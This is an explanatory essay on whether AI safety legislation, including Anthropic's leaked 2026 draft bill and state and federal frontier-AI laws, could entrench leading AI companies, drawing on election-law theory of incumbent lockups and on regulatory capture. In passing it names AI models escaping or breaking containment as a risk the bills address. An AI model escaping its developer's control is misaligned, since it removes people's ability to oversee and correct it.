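# Can AI safety rules be written so that current leaders cannot entrench themselves?

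## Why does it matter who writes AI safety rules?

AI safety rules are laws that require developers of highly capable AI systems to disclose what they are doing, have their systems tested, or hold a system back when it looks dangerous. Lawmakers need technical knowledge to write these rules, and the companies that the rules will bind have much of it. The companies therefore take part by publishing policy frameworks, supporting or opposing bills, giving money to political groups and sometimes drafting the legal text themselves. This gives a company that leads the market a say in the terms on which its rivals may catch up. Elected politicians have a similar influence when they write the rules for their own elections, a problem that election law scholars have studied for decades.

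In October 2026 the AI version of the problem became a public dispute. On the 16th, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) set out the draft's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state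 AI laws.

Safety advocates thought this far too weak. Hashim, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), objected that evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be told to weigh the harm of not issuing one. Hashim did praise parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security and on models that break containment.

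David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's AI czar, attacked the draft from the other side. He would rather discipline the industry through product liability than through any system of approvals, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). The day after the leak, he wrote in a post that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies. But the draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St. reproduced the post in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, Sacks added that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the computing used to train the leading models and that well-funded laboratories can absorb the costs more easily than small ones,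 according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

The two complaints are compatible. The advocates objected that the bill would require too little of the leading companies, while Sacks objected that its duties would extend to smaller ones. A law can be mild for a company with a large compliance staff and still be a serious expense for one with none.

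Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered for the company in a statement that Mowshowitz quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino wrote that lawmakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals in the form of a bill, and that a small number of congressional offices received the result. He said the damage thresholds came from existing California law, and that the preemption wording would change to make clear that states keep a role in matters such as standards for evaluators. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 7 December. He said the team had exceeded its task and called the preemption language too broad, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* in EconoTimes, which also reported that he had not read the text and that the company's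 regulatory position had not changed.

If congressional offices did ask for the text, the episode looks more like ordinary legislative practice than a plot, which is a reason to take it seriously. Mowshowitz objected that a circulated draft works as a template or an anchor, because lawmakers can see from it what the company would settle for even if they enact none of it. Anthropic is not the only leading company to propose rules. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, as Khan noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

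### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, trained on a broad body of data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it converts an input into an output, and takes an enormous number of calculations. Most legislators distinguish these models from ordinary software by counting those calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single calculation on two numbers. The New York State Legislature's RAISE Act applies the word "frontier" to a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning by the developer.

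Few companies work at that scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to examine unreleased models from five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. Here, an incumbent is a company that holds a leading position now, and a challenger is one trying to enter the market or catch up. These labels are relative, so xAI is an incumbent compared with a startup but may be a challenger compared with OpenAI.

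In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, this pushed a White House that favored deregulation to briefly consider government review of models before release. The White House ended up with a voluntary scheme.

### Licences, thresholds and tests

Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. An AI developer would have to apply before training or releasing a frontier model and show that the model was acceptable. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly argued for such licences in 2023. None of the six laws and bills described below requires a licence for a model. Several American proposals instead give the government a blocking power, so the developer may go ahead unless the government makes the case for stopping it.

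A compute threshold determines which developers have duties under a law, while other provisions set out what those duties are. The developer adds up the operations used in training and must meet the duties if the total exceeds the figure in the law. This is useful because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. American laws often add a test of revenue or spending, so that a small company that crosses the threshold has lighter duties than a large one.

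An evaluation mandate is a legal duty to have models or safety practices tested or audited, often by an outside body. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or check whether a company's staff followed its published safety procedures. Mandates differ mainly in who approves the evaluator, who pays it, and what happens after a bad result.

Quartz (2026) reported that the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would require independent tests for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and let the government block dangerous releases. The October draft put this framework into legal language.

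### Six laws and bills

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, a year earlier. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the first large AI company to support it, while large business and technology groups opposed it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

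New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. A follow-up bill replaces the original text with a version much closer to California's. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and they may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

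Illinois had approved SB 315 by June 2026. The bill goes further than California and New York by requiring third-party evaluation. CSIS found that legislators in both of those states had put this requirement in their bills and then removed it, in New York after fierce opposition.

The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which its developer must assess and reduce. Regulators can also designate smaller models as posing such a risk. CSIS judges that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

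The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the main safety bill in the US House of Representatives. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept the preemption of state AI laws, and Lori Trahan agreed after the news about Mythos. They released a broader discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. The largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order. The Act would displace the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It has not passed. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum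 on the Hill* (2026) cites congressional sources who said in September that only a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were then preparing, had a chance of passing before 2027.

The Anthropic draft has the weakest standing of the six. Amodei calls it less than a formal bill, and the company has promised to rewrite part of it.

Incumbents' practices can become law even if no company drafts the text. CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the companies already did became law. The findings in the New York text describe published safety frameworks as a practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily.

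### Motive, benefit and exclusion

People who argue about AI safety rules often conflate three claims: that a company sincerely wants safety, that a rule benefits the company, and that the rule shuts out its rivals. Each can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

SB 53 shows how a rule might benefit a leader without excluding small rivals. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and that it exempted startups. Anthropic would therefore have to change little to comply, and it would gain an advantage because large competitors could no longer drop those practices. Startups below the thresholds could carry on as before. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also say that their bill leaves out smaller companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight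 of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Franklin as saying that it covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

A safety rule proposed in good faith can still exclude competitors. Suppose a company sincerely believes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are dangerous, and persuades Congress to regulate models above that threshold. A challenger just above it has to pay for an evaluator whatever the company's motives were. Excluding competitors need not benefit the incumbent either, because a requirement burdensome enough to drive out small developers may cost a large one more than the competition would have.

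Once the three claims are separated, the October complaints make different charges. The benefit the advocates alleged, from a high bar for blocking a model and evaluators with a reason to be lenient, would go to every frontier developer, including any challenger that reached the frontier. Hashim attributed this to self-protection by a company that a "capricious executive branch" had already targeted, a motive that concerns the government and has little to do with rivals. Sacks alleged exclusion, and proving either his charge or the advocates' would not settle the other.

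The evidence on Anthropic's motive is mixed, and both a sincere company and a calculating one could have acted as it did. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour safety rules, while a rival fund planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In June it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The October draft would have overridden state laws in exchange for a federal standard that safety advocates did not consider rigorous. When Anthropic published its June framework, it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court, as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous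 AI deployments*. Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) immediately predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

Exclusion is easier to investigate because investigators can see who enters a market and who gives up. A safety rule can rightly exclude a reckless developer, but exclusion without a sufficient public reason is a problem. Election lawyers call a rule of competition a "lockup" when incumbents have shaped it and it shuts out challengers without such a reason, whether or not the incumbents were sincere.

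## What does election law say about incumbents who write the rules?

The idea of a lockup grew out of an older argument about judges. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely asked when unelected judges may strike down a law that elected legislators have passed. Ely thought judges should leave a merely foolish law alone, because voters can replace the legislators who passed it. But voters cannot correct a law that stops them from replacing legislators, so he wanted judges to step in when "the ins are choking off the channels of political change" to keep their rivals out of office. Ely also wanted judges to protect minorities from a hostile majority, but election lawyers mostly took up his argument about incumbents. McLoughlin (2009), in *The Elysian Foundations of Election Law*, found that this argument has influenced election law more than any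 other area of constitutional law.

Ely built on the fourth footnote of *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping milk whose butterfat had been replaced with vegetable oil. Justice Harlan Stone wrote in the footnote that judges might look harder at laws that restrict the political processes voters normally use to get bad laws repealed. Ely compared a judge who does this to a referee, who penalises a team for cheating and does not care which team scores. He also compared his approach to antitrust law, which lets firms compete as they like and intervenes when the market itself has stopped working.

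The standard example is Tennessee, whose legislators refused for sixty years to redraw their districts as people moved. Voters in the growing areas had too few representatives, and only the legislators elected under the old map could change it. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court opened the federal courts to such complaints. Issacharoff (2000), in *Oversight of Regulated Political Markets*, argues that the courts were justified in intervening because Tennessee's political process could not correct the problem, and that unequal districts alone would not have been enough.

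### Parties as firms, voters as consumers

Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes set out a theory of political competition in "Politics as Markets" (1998). They treat parties as firms that offer policies, and voters as consumers who choose between those policies at elections. The theory does not require politicians to be public-spirited, because a party that ignores voters loses them to a rival, and the fear of losing them keeps policy close to what citizens want. Competition is therefore a means of making government respond to the people it governs.

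Leaving electoral competition unregulated cannot protect it, because elections do not exist until a state makes rules for them. Issacharoff compares them to baseball, which cannot begin until the players agree on the number of outs. Every rule also limits voters' choices in some way. A filing fee or a signature requirement keeps some candidates off the ballot, but a ballot with no limit on names would be useless, so excluding some candidates does not by itself make a rule unfair.

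American election rules tend to leave two competing parties. Most legislators are elected from single-seat districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger observed that this method favours two large parties and gave two reasons, which Schleicher (2004) sets out in *“Politics as Markets” Reconsidered*. First, voters do not like to waste a vote on a candidate who cannot win, so they move to whichever large party they dislike less. Second, a party with, say, 15 per cent of the vote in every district wins no seats, so ambitious politicians and donors leave it.

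Economists call a market with two sellers a duopoly, and they worry that the two will collude. The Democrats and Republicans compete hard with each other but share an interest in keeping out a third party. Two airlines that wanted to keep out a third would have to persuade a legislature to help them, but the two parties make up the legislature and can write the rules themselves.

Issacharoff and Pildes took the word "lockup" from the law of corporate takeovers. When an outsider tries to buy a company, its managers may lose their jobs. They can defend themselves with a lockup, for example by giving a friendly bidder the right to buy the company's best assets cheaply, which leaves little for other bidders. Courts usually trust managers to run the business but examine these defences more closely, because managers who claim to be protecting the shareholders may be protecting themselves. In the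 political analogy, officeholders are the managers and an election is the takeover bid.

According to Schleicher, the two scholars later replaced the takeover comparison with one to antitrust law, which fits better when both parties support a rule. Takeover law deals with managers who put their own interests ahead of their shareholders'. Antitrust law also covers deals between rivals, and courts consider whether the rivals have raised a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or prohibition that a newcomer faces and they do not. A lockup is such a barrier, and Issacharoff adds that it reinforces itself because the people who can remove it benefit from it.

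He distinguishes a minority holding on to power against the majority of voters, as happened in Tennessee, from a majority that wins power fairly and then uses it to rig the next contest. Hardly anyone defends what happened in Tennessee. Rigging by a majority is the harder case because every government uses its power to make itself popular, and somebody has to decide where this ends and rigging begins.

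A rule can also favour incumbents while applying equally to all candidates. Issacharoff's example is a cap on campaign donations. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in 2000 that a very low cap magnifies the advantage incumbents get from already being known to voters and the press.

The remedy has to come from outside the incumbents, and a regulator they design may not be independent enough. Issacharoff calls this "second-order capture" and gives the Federal Election Commission as his example. Its six members are, by arrangement, three Republicans and three Democrats, and it needs four votes to act, so either party's appointees can block it by voting together. He turns to the courts because federal judges do not depend on the next election, but he regrets having to, since the US Constitution gives them little guidance on how democracy should work.

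Other scholars have less faith in judges. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) argue that Ely was wrong to expect courts to keep the channels of change open, because the historical record does not support him and because judges' ideas of a fair democracy cannot be separated from their ideology. Charles, Fuentes-Rohwer and Peale (2026), in *Reconstructing (The Law of) Democracy*, accept that judicial supervision worked for decades, but partly because the two parties resembled each other and less was at stake between them. They think courts can gain time but reform has to come through politics, now that each party accuses the other of attacking democracy.

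### Minnesota's ban on shared candidates

In April 1994 Andy Dawkins, a Minnesota state representative, was running unopposed in the primary of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, Minnesota's Democratic party. The New Party, a small left-wing party, chose him as its candidate too. Dawkins signed the New Party's papers and the Democrats did not object. Election officials rejected the nomination because Minnesota allowed a candidate to appear on the ballot for only one party, and the New Party sued.

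Election lawyers call this joint nomination fusion. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Timmons v. Twin Cities Area New Party* explains that, where the law allows fusion, the candidate appears on a separate line for each party. Officials then add the votes together. A Democrat who receives 42 per cent of the vote on the Democratic line and 9 per cent on the New Party line would beat a Republican who receives 49 per cent. The New Party's supporters would not have wasted their votes, and the winner would know that those votes decided the election. Fusion removes much of the penalty that Duverger described. Nineteenth-century parties such as the Greenbackers and Populists grew through fusion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997), and most states outlawed it early in the twentieth century.

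The state won in the trial court and lost on appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court then upheld the ban by six votes to three in *Timmons v. Twin Cities Area New Party* (1997). Under the Court's test, an election law that severely burdens a party's freedom of association must serve a compelling reason and go no further than that reason requires. If the burden is lighter, an important reason is usually enough. The outcome therefore depended largely on how severely the ban burdened the New Party.

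The appeals court had thought the burden severe because a party must be free to choose the person who best represents it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's majority disagreed, reasoning that the New Party could still endorse Dawkins and its members could still vote for him on the Democratic line. The party had lost the ability to nominate people who were already running for another party, and a little of its ability to send a message through the vote. The majority considered this a small loss because it thought ballots exist mainly to elect candidates, not to carry messages.

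Minnesota then had to give reasons of moderate weight, and the majority accepted the ones it gave. The state argued that a candidate might turn the ballot into advertising by collecting nominations from parties named after popular slogans. It also argued that a minor party might nominate a popular Democrat, count all of that Democrat's votes as its own, and so reach major-party status without gathering the petition signatures required of minor parties. Its third reason was political stability. The majority did not ask for elaborate evidence of any of these dangers. It added that a state may pass reasonable election rules that "in practice, favor the traditional two-party system", but may not completely shield the two parties from competition.

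*Timmons* was the first case in which the Supreme Court accepted protecting the two-party system as a reason for an election law, according to Hasen's encyclopedia entry, *Timmons v. Twin Cities Area New Party 520 U.S. 351 (1997)*. In 1968 the Court had struck down an Ohio law that gave the Republicans and Democrats a near monopoly.

The fusion ban is close to a textbook lockup. Legislatures full of Democrats and Republicans maintained it, and it took from small parties what Issacharoff calls the most successful third-party strategy in American history. He objects that the majority accepted the state's reasons without evidence that fusion confuses voters. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that a law should be harder to defend if it was meant to disadvantage minor parties and had done so.

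The worry about borrowed votes had some substance, but Minnesota could have addressed it with a narrower rule, such as counting only the votes on a party's own line towards major-party status. If a narrower rule would work and incumbents choose the wider one, the public reason begins to look insufficient.

The decision still stands. The New Jersey Appellate Division relied on it in 2025 when it considered the state's century-old ban on fusion voting, and the state's highest court then declined to hear the case (Biryukov, 2025, *NJ Supreme Court declines to hear fusion voting case*).

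### How much competition is enough?

Condemning the fusion ban is easier than saying how much competition an election should have. The election law scholars Daniel Lowenstein and Richard Hasen objected that the market theory has no neutral measure of this. If the price of bread is far above what it costs to bake, that suggests to an economist that bakers face too little competition, but politics has no similar gap to measure. In a 1998 comment on the article, Hasen accepted that having a second party is better than one-party rule, but he doubted that anyone could show that a third party, or its influence on the other two, was a further improvement.

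The year before, Hasen had published an article arguing that states should not be allowed to protect the Democrats and Republicans from competition, so he was not defending the fusion ban. He prefers to start from the rights of voters and parties rather than the health of a political market. Pildes (2014) replies in *Romanticizing Democracy, Political Fragmentation, and the Decline of American Government* that people who start from rights tend to overlook how a rule changes the organisation of political power.

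Antitrust law offers a partial answer to the lack of a measure for how much competition there should be. A prosecutor can convict two builders of rigging their bids without knowing how many builders a city should have. Similarly, a judge can ask whether a particular rule keeps someone out and whether the reason for it is sound. Those questions are enough to judge an outright ban on fusion but not a filing fee, because almost everyone accepts some fee and the dispute is over the amount. To call $500 fair and $5,000 a lockup, a judge needs some idea of how many candidates there should be, which is the problem Lowenstein and Hasen raised.

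Schleicher accepts the comparison with markets but argues that Issacharoff and Pildes picked the wrong kind of market. Some industries are natural monopolies, in which one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. Local electricity distribution is an example, since a second set of wires down every street would be wasteful. Regulators let the monopolist keep its position rather than try to attract a second firm, but they stop it from overcharging and promote competition in neighbouring markets that can support it.

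Schleicher argues that American elections are a natural duopoly. Duverger's two pressures will produce two large parties whatever the courts do, and two is also the best number under this voting method. With three serious candidates, most voters may oppose the winner. For example, if 40 per cent of voters support a conservative and two progressives split the other 60, the conservative can win. In such a race, a rule that steers voters towards two parties makes the result more representative. Schleicher thinks courts should tolerate such rules and instead protect competition within the parties by making it easier to get on a primary ballot. He reads *Timmons* as consistent with this approach.

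This is a serious objection, because it offers a public reason for some rules that look like barriers to entry. But it fits fusion badly, because the danger in a third party is that it splits the vote, and fusion adds votes together. Duverger's law also describes only a tendency, since Britain and Canada count votes in the same way and have had more than two parties in parliament for generations. And Schleicher grants in a footnote that the two parties stay attentive to voters only if a newcomer could displace one of them, so a law that guaranteed their places would remove the threat his argument depends on.

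### Safe seats as a cartel

Besides avoiding competition from third parties, incumbents can agree not to compete with each other. In "Gerrymandering and Political Cartels" (2002), Issacharoff compared politicians who draw districts together to firms that divide up a territory. If one firm sells only in the north and the other only in the south, each has a monopoly in its own region, although the country still has two firms. Two parties can do the same by giving each other safe seats.

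In *Gaffney v. Cummings* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Connecticut could divide seats roughly according to the strength of the two major parties, overturning a lower court's rejection of the plan. The state's legislature had failed to agree on new districts in 1971, and so had a commission of eight party appointees. The job then went to a board of three judges, one picked by a Democratic leader, one by a Republican leader, and the third by the first two judges. The board used the votes in the previous three statewide elections to draw districts intended to give each party its proportionate number of seats, a policy it called "political fairness".

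Such a plan can be fair to the parties and still leave voters little choice. Suppose a state has ten districts and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. One map makes five districts 65 per cent Democratic and the other five 65 per cent Republican, so each party wins five seats, which matches its support. If 5 per cent of voters in every district then switch from the Republicans to the Democrats, the Democrats have 55 per cent of the state but only 40 per cent in the Republican districts, and no seat changes hands.

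In the 2002 US congressional elections, the first after a round of redistricting, challengers defeated only four incumbents, and no challenger in California won more than 40 per cent of the vote (Pildes 2006). Two years later, none of the 153 congressional and state legislative seats at stake in California changed party (Kang 2007). Kang also describes Issacharoff's drastic remedy, which was for the Supreme Court to strike down any redistricting plan drawn by elected officials, whatever the plan contained. Judges would then only have to determine who drew the plan, without deciding how competitive a district should be.

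Nathaniel Persily, an election law scholar who has drawn districts for courts, answered in "In Defense of Foxes Guarding Henhouses" (2002). He argued that incumbents have many advantages besides the map, including money and familiar names, and would keep winning in districts that someone else had drawn. Drawing districts also involves political choices, such as which communities belong together and whether a state should keep its experienced members of Congress. Persily thought legislators could reasonably bargain over these choices, and he doubted that a judge or a commission would be any more neutral. Persily (2004) added from experience that competitive districts are very hard to draw because voters have sorted themselves into Democratic cities and Republican countryside.

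His reply weakens the case that safe seats show a cartel, since a state can have many safe seats without any deal, but it does not refute the charge. Voters sort themselves gradually, so sorting does not easily explain why the least competitive congressional election on record came right after a redistricting. Pildes himself wrote only about what would follow "if" self-dealing had contributed.

The ten-district example also supports Persily's position in one respect. Suppose a mapmaker who cares only about competition makes all ten districts evenly balanced. The same 5 per cent shift would then give the Democrats every seat with 55 per cent of the vote, and leave 45 per cent of the state with no representative from the party it supports. In this case, making the districts competitive makes the result less proportionate. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Just Elections* (2002)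 that competition is one of several values in an electoral system, and Pamela Karlan, a law professor, warned against treating politics as simply another market. If they are right, proof that a rule reduces competition is a reason to question the rule but is not enough to reject it.

### Entrenchment without touching the election rules

Incumbents can secure their position by changing ballots and maps, but also through ordinary policy. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call the first method formal entrenchment and the second functional entrenchment. Formal entrenchment changes the rules for elections, for repealing laws or for amending constitutions. A legislature would be doing this openly if it passed a statute and declared it unrepealable. Functional entrenchment leaves those rules alone and changes who has enough political power to use them.

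Wisconsin is their clearest example. In 2011 its Republican legislature sharply reduced the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which supply Democratic campaigns with money and volunteers. The law exempted all the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. The party's leader in the state senate said that without union money President Obama would find it much harder to win re-election. The law weakened the governor's opponents without taking away anyone's right to vote or redrawing any districts. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2013.

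Social Security, the American public pension, is an example of the same mechanism working through supporters instead of opponents. Congress could repeal it with an ordinary statute, but it survives because millions of people receive it or expect to, and they vote. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this when he designed the programme, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

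Levinson and Sachs describe two other forms of functional entrenchment besides helping allies and weakening opponents. Officeholders can change who belongs to the political community, for instance through immigration policy, or move a decision to a body that is likely to favour their side. To compare methods of entrenchment, Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that wins power and fears that its successors will repeal its climate policy. It could try to amend the constitution, pass a supposedly unrepealable law or tilt the election rules. It could also give broad powers to a sympathetic environmental agency, or create tradeable emission permits so that the companies holding them would fight to keep the system. The coalition might not care which method it used, but courts and legal scholars would object strongly to some and ignore the rest.

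Levinson and Sachs doubt that the difference in treatment makes sense. They considered possible justifications, such as that formal entrenchment does more harm or is easier to recognise, and found none fully persuasive. But they also acknowledge that their argument could cover almost every successful policy, since such policies create supporters who will defend them. If all of that counts as entrenchment, the word no longer separates an abuse of power from ordinary politics. Americans even celebrate some entrenchment, since a constitution exists largely to keep the next majority from changing certain rights and rules.

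The two examples still differ in how well their stated purposes explain them. People can rely on a public pension in old age only if it lasts for decades, so its durability serves its supporters' stated purpose. Wisconsin's governor presented the union law as a budget measure, but a need to save money does not explain why the unions that had endorsed him kept their rights. An exemption that the stated purpose cannot explain is evidence of self-dealing, and a judge can examine it without a theory of how much competition is ideal.

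Any entrenchment caused by an AI safety law would normally be functional. A compute threshold or a testing requirement doesn't change the procedures for amending or repealing the law. If it entrenches the leading companies, it does so by affecting which of their rivals are still in business and able to lobby when the legislature returns to the subject.

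## Does the comparison hold for AI companies?

An AI company has no vote in a legislature. Tennessee's legislators kept their old districts for sixty years by declining to draw new ones, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI must persuade lawmakers who have other supporters and can refuse. Ely wanted judges to step in when a law stops voters from replacing the legislators who passed it. A bad AI safety law does not stop voters from electing someone who promises to repeal it, so the election-law theory gives courts little reason to strike it down. The theory may still help people recognise a law that protects the leading companies.

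AI models can also injure third parties, a risk with no close counterpart in elections. A small party on the ballot may confuse voters or split a vote, but a model that helps someone build a biological weapon could kill people who never used it and could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer supplier. Regulators can therefore have a far stronger reason to exclude a competitor than Minnesota had to reject the New Party's nomination. But a bad rule is also easier to defend when the danger is grave and hard for outsiders to check.

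A third difference is that customers can change supplier at any time. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), contrasted a traveller, who can choose between train and plane for each trip, with a public that must decide which to subsidise. The public decides rarely, and its decision binds everyone, including people who never travel. A market leader whose customers can leave next week is less secure than an officeholder with years left to serve. But a safety law is a public decision of the kind Stigler described, and if it keeps a challenger from selling, customers cannot switch to that challenger.

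### How an industry gets the rules it wants

Stigler's main claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mostly for the industry's benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the benefit with existing firms. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

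Voters put up with such rules because each loses too little to make studying the subject worthwhile. By Stigler's figure, limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, but any one driver lost little, while a refiner gained a lot. In return for such rules, the industry gives a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. A company can therefore get legislators to act for it even though it cannot vote.

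One of Stigler's examples resembles a safety rule. In the early 1930s railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Protecting the roads cannot explain that difference. But when Stigler compared the limits in all the states, he found that they were looser where the roads were better, where farmers owned many trucks, and where trucks threatened the railways less. So the limits apparently served a public purpose, protecting the roads, as well as the private interests of the railways.

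Stigler's theory is weaker at explaining where regulation comes from. The economist Sam Peltzman pointed out in a 2021 essay for ProMarket that industries often resist new regulation, as they resisted the labour laws of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s. Once they lose, they usually gain a prominent role in how the regulation works. So a company that fights an AI bill may still have a large influence later, for example when an agency decides what evaluators must test.

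Regulation can also help a company that has to pay for it. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983) that a firm may profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs by more. Suppose the law requires a test that costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is $1 a year per subscriber for a developer with 10 million subscribers, and $20 for one with 500,000. If the smaller company has to raise its price or close, and the larger one can then charge $3 more a year, the larger one gains $2 on every subscriber it keeps, after paying for the test.

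Rules with a sound purpose can have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples. Large drug companies can afford to prove a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones. The American banking rules of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business.

When Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that some companies feared he would succeed in removing expensive requirements. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compares these companies to the supporters of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which politicians can cite in public, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day.

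The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It adds that nobody in such an alliance has to be cynical, since people in the industry may share the advocates' fears. The October 2026 dispute does not fit this account well, because Yandle's two groups want the same strict law, but the safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft as too weak.

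Some scholars, including Thomas Metcalf in "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025), argue that AI is especially open to capture. Drawing on Stigler and Metcalf, Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents. Dickinson would rely instead on general law, such as liability for harm and the law against fraud. R Street emphasises that the public is frightened of AI, which makes intervention popular, and that the companies understand their systems much better than officials do. Better information could help a company obtain a rule that burdens its rivals, but it could equally help the company persuade officials that no rule is needed.

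*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that, in recent decades, technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It expects pressure on an AI regulator from other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

The most direct evidence comes from interviews reported in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a good law that companies wanted is not capture, and neither is a bad law that they did not influence.

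The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities, research organisations and civil society, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

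| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer attention towards some problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Release or withhold information selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
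| Media capture | Influence journalists and news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to politicians' campaigns, or personal gifts | 4 |

Most interviewees feared that companies would face weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and two were sceptical. One thought that AI developers were not trying to build such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant compared with "billion-dollar training runs". A former congressional staffer described something closer to a lockup, in which large companies get their existing practices written into law, so that they spend little more while competitors must meet the same standard. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured.

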